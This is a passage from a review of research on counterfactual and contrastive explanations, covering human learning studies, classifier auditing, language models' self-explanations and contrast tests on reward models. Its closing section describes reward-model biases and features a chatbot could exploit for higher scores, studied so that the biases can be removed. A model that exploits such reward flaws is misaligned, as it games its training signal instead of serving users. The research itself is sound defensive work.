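| Alcohol limit | The researchers' | Predicted the app's decision | 64% correct against 59% |
| Film reviews and incomes | The researchers' | Predicted the classifier's decision | No clear change |
| Insulin doses | The researchers' | Decided whether to follow advice | No gain |
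| House prices, first task | The researchers' | Estimated the true price with the prediction in view | No clear gain from single alternatives |
| House prices, second task | The researchers' | Predicted the model's price | No gain |

The Alien Zoo is the only task here in which the alternative is a good answer to the next question. In the other tasks, the alternative gives a fact about one case, and people have to generalise from it to a different case, as an auditor must.

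Kuhl and colleagues attribute their success to interactivity and a concrete goal. Their players act, see the result and try again, while participants in many other studies read a series of explanations and then take a test. They contrast their game with a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, in which people chose values for features called A, B and C and learned whether the system's output was "a" or "b". Kuhl and colleagues report that these "what-if" explanations were no better than none. Warren and colleagues say of the same research that what-if explanations did help compared with none, but not appreciably more than other kinds. In either case, what-if explanations of this sort are closer to membership queries than to nearest alternatives, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether nearness helps.

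Interactivity could well matter, because players who choose their own meals can query whatever they are unsure about, as the learners studied by Mansouri and colleagues do. But it doesn't explain all the results. Participants in the alcohol study couldn't choose their cases and still improved slightly, while those who predicted the house-price model got feedback after every guess and didn't improve. None of these experiments kept the task the same and varied only interactivity.

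Complexity is another possible explanation. The aliens' diet depended on two or three of five plants, and the alcohol app used five features. The house-price model used ten, and a film review can vary in many more ways. A person can remember "plant 4 should be one or two", but can't easily combine twenty alternatives into a rule when each changes several of ten features.

A small addition to the Alien Zoo would help settle whether players learn the rule or copy the suggestions. After the last round, the researchers could show everyone the same unfamiliar meals, for which copying would not help, and ask which would make the pack grow.

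### Understanding, and the feeling of it

People's reports are a poor guide to what they learned. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons. For film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of predicting correctly, so they found no evidence that better-rated explanations were more useful. In the alcohol study, the counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. In the Alien Zoo, the closest and plausible groups gave almost identical ratings, although their packs differed.

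Objective tests can also give different results from one another. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a system that recommends items to groups. People were less accurate when they had to find a change that would alter the recommendation than when they predicted the recommendation or looked for errors in it. This counterfactual task also took almost two minutes on average, compared with under a minute for the others. Studies that each used only one of these tests could reach different conclusions about the same participants.

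Mixing up the measures can also make a result look worse than it is. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) describe counterfactual explanations as less understandable. Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than feature scores, but the study did not test whether people could predict the model's outputs.

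In the study, 288 participants decided whether to grant each of eight loans. The AI system was right about five of the eight. The counterfactual group saw three alternatives generated by DiCE for each application. This group's decisions tended to be more accurate than those of people with no AI help, but the difference was not significant at the study's threshold of .01 (p = .015).

An exploratory analysis suggests that the improvement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 2.4 in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what happened with the insulin advice, where explanations made people more likely to accept errors. The effect is also useful to a loan officer, who has to decide when to overrule a model and may never need to learn its whole rule.

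## Teaching people categories by contrast

Someone learning to identify birds or read mammograms wants to know the real categories, as the trainee loan officer did. A classifier that is right about most cases might teach them the categories by showing contrasts.

### Swapping parts of birds

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tried this with a neural network that recognises 200 species of bird. It labelled 79.4% of test photographs correctly, much better than an untrained person could. The nearest alternative to a photograph usually looks identical to it, so the researchers built visible changes out of a second photograph. To explain why the network calls a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant, their program works as follows:

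1. It takes the auklet photograph and a photograph that the network labels as a cormorant.
2. The first part of the network turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, in which each cell holds 512 numbers describing one region.
3. The program copies one cell of the cormorant's grid over one cell of the auklet's and runs the rest of the network on the result. It tries all 2,401 combinations and keeps the swap that most raises the probability of "cormorant".
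4. It repeats the search, leaving out earlier swaps, until the label changes.

The learner sees both photographs with the swapped regions, such as the two beaks, marked. Changing the label took an average of 5.3 swaps for similar species and 7.4 for species chosen at random, so swapping one marked region usually moves the image towards the boundary but not across it.

In the teaching test, 26 graduate students learned to tell pairs of species apart. Each session covered two species, with nine training photographs and then five test photographs. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the contrast, a second saw a heat map of the region that most supported the network's label, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. Test accuracy was 78.8% with contrasts, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% with neither.

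The statistical support is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that contrasts beat no explanation at 87% confidence and beat heat maps at 51%. If contrasts and heat maps were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about half the time. In a follow-up, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning also did better with contrasts, answering 72.4% correctly, compared with 61.7% without explanations.

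Besides the marked regions, the contrastive feedback included a photograph of the other species in a similar pose. People who were told only that they were wrong did not see this photograph, so some of the gain may have come from it.

### Marking the difference, and matching the parts

In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) pointed out that learners in this test could use cues outside the marked regions, so in their own test they darkened the rest of each photograph. They also replaced the search with a calculation that multiplies three scores for each region: how strongly it supports the first species, how little it supports the second, and how confident the network is there. Swapping the two species in this calculation gives the region to highlight in the other photograph.

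The learners studied ten pairs of photographs of two warblers that cannot be told apart by colour alone. Before the lesson, every learner answered "don't know" to every question. Afterwards they got 95% right, compared with 60% for learners who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for those who saw whole, unmarked photographs.

The learners who scored 77% also studied ten contrasting pairs, which alone took them well above the 50% expected from guessing. Marking the relevant regions added another 18 points. But the test used only two species, and the gain may be smaller for others.

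SCOUT doesn't require the two highlighted regions to show the same body part, and nor does the method of Goyal and colleagues, whose swaps joined matching parts only 20% of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, made matching part of the search. A second network scores how likely two regions are to show the same part, and the program picks the swap that maximises

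$$\log(\text{probability of the other species}) + 0.4\,\log(\text{match score})$$

This makes swaps between matching parts more likely but does not guarantee them. When the program could also choose among several photographs of the other species, the share of first swaps that were between the same parts rose from 17% to 40%.

For their teaching test, Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and used 155 pairs of species. They called the species "A" and "B", since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" gives the answer away. Workers studied ten pairs of photographs with everything outside the highlighted regions blurred, and then classified ten test items. Accuracy was:

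| How the researchers chose the photographs | Goyal and colleagues' method | SCOUT | Matching parts favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Where the new method matched parts more often than the others | 64.3% | 62.8% | 82.1% |

The second row exaggerates the new method's usual advantage, as the researchers intended. It mainly shows a weakness in the other two methods, whose learners did 12 to 15 points worse than with random photographs. Highlighting a wing in one photograph and a head in the other teaches a person little, even if both regions matter to the classifier. With random photographs, favouring matching parts gained only three or four points. Everyone in this study saw highlighted pairs, so the study doesn't show whether such pairs teach better than ordinary labelled photographs.

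### What comparison does

Psychologists suggest that matching would matter because people compare two things by first lining up their corresponding parts, and then mostly notice differences between those parts. Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, gave people a list of word pairs and a few minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could. People listed differences for more of the similar pairs, such as "hotel" and "motel", than of the dissimilar ones, such as "magazine" and "kitten". A magazine and a kitten differ in far more ways, but they have few corresponding parts. This supports using near pairs, as Winston did with near misses, for a reason unrelated to geometry.

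Contrast can also come from the order of the examples. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed people six landscapes by each of twelve painters. They presented some painters' works one painter at a time and mixed the others together. People were better at naming the painter of a new work if they had studied that painter's works in the mixed set, although most believed that studying one painter at a time had worked at least as well.

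Mixing painters also puts more time between two works by the same one, and spacing is known to help memory. *Learning Painting Styles* (Kang and Pashler, 2012) separated the effect of spacing from that of contrast. Spacing out one painter's works with unrelated filler did not help, while showing works by different painters side by side helped about as much as mixing them. So the benefit seems to come from the contrast between painters. But these experiments did not look for the most similar pair of paintings, so they support showing different categories together but provide little evidence about how similar the examples should be.

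A learner can notice a difference without knowing what it means. In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) had college students look for patterns in simplified data from contrasting psychology experiments, then gave them a lecture on the theory. About a week later, these students predicted the results of a new experiment better than students who had summarised a text before the lecture. They did better than students who had analysed the contrasting cases twice without hearing the lecture, too, so the cases prepared students to learn from the explanation but did not replace it.

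### Learning from examples far from the boundary

Several experiments found that clear-cut examples taught people more than examples near the boundary. Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in Decision Making Arise from Limits in Memory Retrieval*, used categories in which the same item could belong to either category, as when predicting which baseball team will win. They idealised the training examples, for instance by reducing the variety within each category or by always giving an item its more likely label. In all three of their studies, including one with real baseball games, people trained this way did better on realistic test items.

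Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, found that people who trained only on relatively unambiguous mammograms classified a range of new ones more accurately than people who trained on a representative mix. But the first group had trouble with test images very unlike those they had trained on.

The proposed explanation is noisy memory. To classify something new, a person recalls a few similar examples, and if the two categories' examples are close together, some of the memories that come back will be from the wrong one. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a standard model of this process. Suppose people are learning to sort lines into "short" and "long", with lengths scaled from 0 to 1 and the boundary at 0.5. The chance of answering "long" is

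$$P(\text{long})=\frac{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}}{(b+S_{\text{long}})^{\gamma}+(b+S_{\text{short}})^{\gamma}},\qquad S=\sum_i e^{-c\,d_i}$$

Each $S$ is the total similarity between the test line and the remembered examples of one category, and $d_i$ is the difference in length between the test line and one of those examples. The constant $c$ sets how fast similarity falls as that difference grows, $b$ stands for irrelevant memories, and $\gamma$ is larger for someone who consults more memories before answering.

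Suppose a learner has no irrelevant memories ($b=0$) and has studied equal numbers of short and long examples, in two clusters a distance $g$ apart. For a test line beyond both clusters, the $S$ for the nearer cluster is $e^{cg}$ times the $S$ for the farther one, so the odds of a correct answer are $e^{\gamma c g}$. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to earlier data on people and got $c=2.96$ and $\gamma=4.80$. With those values, 95% accuracy requires a gap of 0.21. Someone with a $\gamma$ ten times larger needs a gap of 0.02, and so loses almost nothing by studying examples close to the boundary.

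Restoring the fitted value of $b$, 5.07, gives the following chances of a correct answer after ten examples on each side:

| Length of the test line | Examples at 0.435 and 0.565 | Examples at 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 71% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 65% | 92% |

Near examples help only with test lines within about 0.08 of the boundary, and they hurt everywhere else. With $\gamma$ ten times larger, every figure in the table would be above 99%.

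The far examples have a hidden advantage here because the teacher placed them at equal distances from the boundary, and this learner effectively puts the boundary halfway between the clusters. If the far examples were at 0.10 and 0.75, the learner's boundary would be at 0.425, and the learner would tend to call lines between 0.425 and 0.5 "long". With a near pair at 0.435 and 0.565, the learner can't misplace the boundary by more than 0.065, wherever it lies between them. So near pairs should help people who will face borderline cases, people with good records to consult, and people whose teacher doesn't know where the boundary is, but they should hurt people who must rely on memory and will mostly see ordinary cases.

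Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people on 20 lines each and tested them on 60. People trained only on lines far from the boundary, or on lines spread evenly outwards from it, did better than people trained only on lines near it. The near group even did worse than a group trained on randomly drawn lines, some of which had misleading labels. The spread group did about as well as the far group, which suggests that harder examples do little harm when people also see easier ones.

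After the test, the researchers showed everyone the two near lines side by side, and 97% could say which was longer. During training, people had seen one line at a time, each at a random place on the screen, so they had never compared a short line with a long one directly. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against near-boundary examples than against contrast pairs. The bird lessons showed both photographs at once, and people could often put the difference into a phrase, such as "black throat", which is easier to remember than an exact length. This may be why near pairs worked for birds and failed for lines, but none of these experiments showed people the same near examples both together and separately.

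Researchers also disagree about which examples should come first. Yule, Perham and colleagues, at the *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, cite evidence for moving from easy discriminations to harder ones, and propose teaching people to read mammograms this way. *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration*, a study of sound categories, cites evidence for starting with examples close to the boundary when a category depends on combining several cues. Someone who starts with easy examples of such a category can classify them correctly using one cue and may never learn to combine the cues.

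### Contrasting with what the learner would have said

In all these lessons, the contrast depends on the categories or the classifier. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) instead bases the contrast on the mistake the learner is likely to make.

Their participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An AI system recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates is better for flexibility. It leaves out everything on which the two exercises are equal.

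To find the likely human choice, the researchers trained two scoring models with the same features. One learned its weights from an expert's choices and the other from ordinary people's. The foil is the exercise that the second model scores highest, excluding the AI's recommendation. The program compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights, and a language model turns the differences into sentences. These explanations are contrastive but not counterfactual, because Natalie stays the same and only the recommendation changes.

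The analysis covered 628 people, who answered five questions alone, then fourteen with one of five kinds of help, and then five more alone. Accuracy on the last five, adjusted for the first five, was:

| Help with the middle questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
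| AI's choice contrasted with the person's own answer | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from the one-sided explanation (p = .02), though the difference of eight percentage points on five questions is less than half a question. The comparison with no help is less reliable because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help, which makes those groups look somewhat better.

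The random contrasts are the best test of whether the choice of foil matters, since those explanations had the same format as the ones with a predicted foil. People shown the predicted foil did six points better, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, so it was still worth comparing. People who saw their own answer as the foil didn't learn significantly more than those given one-sided explanations. This group had to answer before seeing any explanation, and when they agreed with the AI they got a one-sided explanation instead of a contrast.

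Among people who had AI help, feeling competent did not correlate with actual learning, and enjoying the task had a very weak negative correlation with it. The post-test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasted.

While the help was available, contrasts made no clear difference to people's decisions. People chose the best exercise 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with the one-sided explanation. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. This was partly because of the study's design. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the predicted foil was also wrong, and usually less tempting, so the contrast never pointed people to the right answer.

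## Using contrasts to understand and audit models, including language models

An analyst often needs to know one thing about a model, such as whether it uses postcodes, rather than its whole decision boundary. A contrast pair gives the analyst a testable claim that a specific change to the input, with everything else held fixed, changes the output.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving the language model Gemma-3-27B. A user's script contained a function, randomNum, that takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, Gemma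 made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

The pair shows that Gemma relied on names that should have been irrelevant, but it doesn't show which names cause the error, so the researchers tried others. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, which supports the more specific claim that names suggesting a range mislead the model.

Without such follow-up tests, someone can infer a false rule from an accurate contrast. Suppose a model predicts that a 24-year-old with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000 a year, and that a 30-year-old with the same degree earns more. Age made the difference here, but that doesn't mean the model always predicts higher incomes for older people. It may well predict a low income for a 90-year-old.

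### Features that must be present or absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides an explanation into two parts, using terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features that is enough for the classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the classification if they were present. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

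Their contrastive explanation method looks for a pertinent negative by searching for an addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that minimises

$$c\, f(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises additions that leave the original class ahead of the others. The next two keep the addition small and confined to a few features. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce real examples, to penalise unrealistic ones, which it reproduces poorly. For a pertinent positive, the method searches for a small part of the input that the model still assigns to the original class when everything else is blank.

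For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would turn it into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. But unlike a general counterfactual search, a search for pertinent negatives can only add features, not remove them, so it may miss the nearest alternative.

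Pertinent positives can show how little evidence a classifier needs. Without the autoencoder, the network classified a small piece of the tail of a 2 as a 2. With the autoencoder, the method highlighted more of the digit, which is easier to read but less useful to an auditor looking for this weakness.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to judge explanations of a network that rates invoices for fraud risk. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations. The test used only 45 invoices, so the gap between the pertinent positives and LIME is fewer than two invoices. An expert can also find an explanation reasonable without being able to predict the network's next rating.

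One invoice in this test had a medium risk rating, which could be contrasted with either "high" or "low". The method found that "high" was closer and identified a feature that would have raised the rating. This explains why the rating wasn't high, but not why it wasn't low.

### Auditing with a single query

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode on a loan application or pen marks on an X-ray. A classifier is sensitive to a feature if changing only that feature can change the decision. The auditor knows what kind of classifier it is but not its weights, and the owner answers each query with a label and an explanation.

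An auditor who sees only the model's labels can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being audited. If the decision changes in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one change.

If the classifier is linear and the explanation is the nearest alternative by straight-line distance, one query is enough to learn the decision boundary. The step from the input to the alternative is parallel to the weight vector, so a feature that doesn't change in that step has a weight of zero.

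| Explanation | Classifier | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, random pairs | Any | order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ |
| None, learning the weights | Linear, $d$ features | order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| A region around the input with the same label | Linear, $d$ features | about the same as learning the weights |
| The path through the tree | Decision tree with $V$ nodes | order $V$ |
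| Nearest alternative | Linear, $d$ features | 1 |

In the first row, $\varepsilon$ is the share of decision-changing pairs that the auditor must be able to detect, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing them. The third row describes explanations known as anchors. In the worst case, they give the auditor no information beyond the label, but Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors on real datasets considerably reduced the number of queries.

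The single-query audit depends on which distance the software minimises. In the earlier bank example, software that minimises the sum of the absolute changes may alter only savings even though income also counts, and an auditor who assumed straight-line distance would miss the effect of income. If the boundary is curved, a feature that is irrelevant for one applicant may be decisive for another.

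The result also assumes that the owner answers truthfully. A bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could return a more distant applicant with the same postcode. That applicant would get the loan, so an auditor who checked only the decision would notice nothing wrong.

### Editing text

The nearest alternative is harder to define for text. Adding "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Even with an agreed measure of distance, proving that an edit is the smallest that works would require ruling out every smaller edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the space of possible texts is unlimited.

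In practice, analysts look for small edits that work:

1. A program proposes edits, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review, or a language model suggests rewrites.
2. The analyst runs the model on each edited text in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer can't influence the new one.
3. The analyst keeps the edits that change the output, usually preferring the smallest.

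When the output is text too, the analyst also has to choose a foil, because a language model picks each word from a huge vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) argues that it helps to ask why the model chose one word instead of another (the foil). If we ask only why the model predicted "barking", standard methods tend to highlight the preceding word.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for informative edits. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused the change, and the story remained a comedy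 when the agent replaced the phrase with "I love being accepted". Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

### Asking a language model for its own nearest alternative

Asking the model itself would take even less effort. A doctor might ask what would have to be different for a model to rate a patient's heart disease risk as low, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would be enough. Mayne and colleagues tested whether such answers are true.

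They avoided the problem of unlimited text by using three small prediction tasks, each with a limited set of possible inputs:

- whether someone earns more than $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936)

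The researchers wrote out every combination as a prompt and recorded each model's prediction, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to change each input so that its prediction would change. An answer was valid if the model made the other prediction for the changed input, whether or not either prediction was true.

Distance here is the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over all features. The excess distance is how much further away the model's answer is than the nearest alternative. Suppose a house has 4,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest alternative that the model would put above $1.5 million has another 1,000 square feet. That alternative is 0.03 away. If the model instead gives the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and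 four floors, its answer is 0.62 away, so the excess distance is 0.59.

One prompt asked simply for a change, and another asked for the smallest change and explained how to measure it. Averaged over seven models, the results were:

| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Any change: exactly nearest | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance | Smallest change: exactly nearest |
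|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 9% | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make any change, their answers were nearly always valid but not very informative. Asked for a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models had to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction. If nobody checks these answers, they mislead the reader into thinking the boundary is closer than it is. The small excess distances in this setting cover only the valid answers, which tended to come from inputs already close to the boundary.

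The same trade-off appeared under three other distances and twenty rewordings of each prompt, which the researchers tried with one of the models. They also looked for the cause:

- **Unstable predictions.** They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its invalid answers, 91.4% stayed invalid under every wording, so a shifting boundary can't explain most of the failures.
- **Difficulty with the distance.** Given four houses, o3 always picked the one closest to a fifth, yet only 40% of its smallest changes to houses were valid.
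- **Failure to predict themselves.** In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never explicitly asked what it would itself predict for the changed house. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on free text, using film reviews and natural language inference. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families for minimal edits that would change their own predictions. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. These results are more encouraging, but a close edit isn't necessarily the closest possible one, and there is no way to check this in free text. Both families date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether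 the newest models can find their own boundaries.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the words behind their prediction before editing those words. The edits looked like better explanations because they were smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the prediction less often, so they were less accurate about the model.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

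An explanation can also be useful without stating an alternative, if it helps someone predict what the model will do with a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

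For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The implied answers matched GPT-4's actual answers 81% to 84% of the time and GPT-3.5's about 77% of the time, on yes/no questions where guessing would get 50%. The match rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with how convincing people found the explanations. The study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

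Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models, acting as predictors, saw the tested model's first answer and predicted its second, once with its explanation and once without. The score is

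$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

so a rise from 80% to 86% scores 0.3, because the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The contrast pair shows that gender affected the choice, which the stated principle did not reveal.

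*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* ran a similar before-and-after test with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

These results are consistent with the failures on nearest alternatives. An explanation that gives blood pressure as the main reason can help a reader predict the model's answer when blood pressure falls sharply, even if the model cannot correctly state the reading at which its answer would change.

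It is less clear whether models have information about themselves that other models lack. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained two small models to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself.

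Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour of Gemma or a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. None of the tools made Claude more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour, which is what a contrast pair tests.

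### Contrasts for reward models

A reward model's score means little by itself, but its preference between two responses is a decision with a boundary. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred response to be worse, and the other to be better, on each of 15 qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. If a rewrite reverses the preference, that quality probably matters to the reward model. Otherwise, the preference is robust to that particular change.

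On two datasets of short responses, the method found reversals from both directions in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a third, with much longer responses, it found them in only 33%. Rewrites that didn't target particular qualities reached at most 26% on any of the three.

Some rewrites exposed faults. One reward model correctly preferred a response that declined to help someone bet on dog fights, but it scored that response higher when GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful to the user or to include false information. Two other reward models both preferred a response that withheld information about the owner of a phone number. The first reversed its preference when the response was made less assertive or less appropriate in tone, while the second did so only when the response was made less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had better reasons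 for the same choice, although this is a single example, selected to illustrate the difference.

A rewrite may also change more than the quality it targets. *RATE* (2024) shows this with a mixed film review that praised the acting but called the story a jumble of subplots. A language model rewrote it as negative, then rewrote the result as positive. The second rewrite called the story "a rich tapestry of subplots", which removed the original criticism. If a reward model scores the original and the second rewrite differently, the difference can't come from sentiment, because both count as positive.

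Contrasts can help find false clues as well as confirm them. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide in advance which ones to test, such as length or flattery. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six features that a chatbot might exploit to get higher scores. It then used GPT-4o to add these features to the worse response in each training pair without improving its substance, and trained three reward models on the resulting pairs. All three did better on two tests for such biases and largely kept their general performance.
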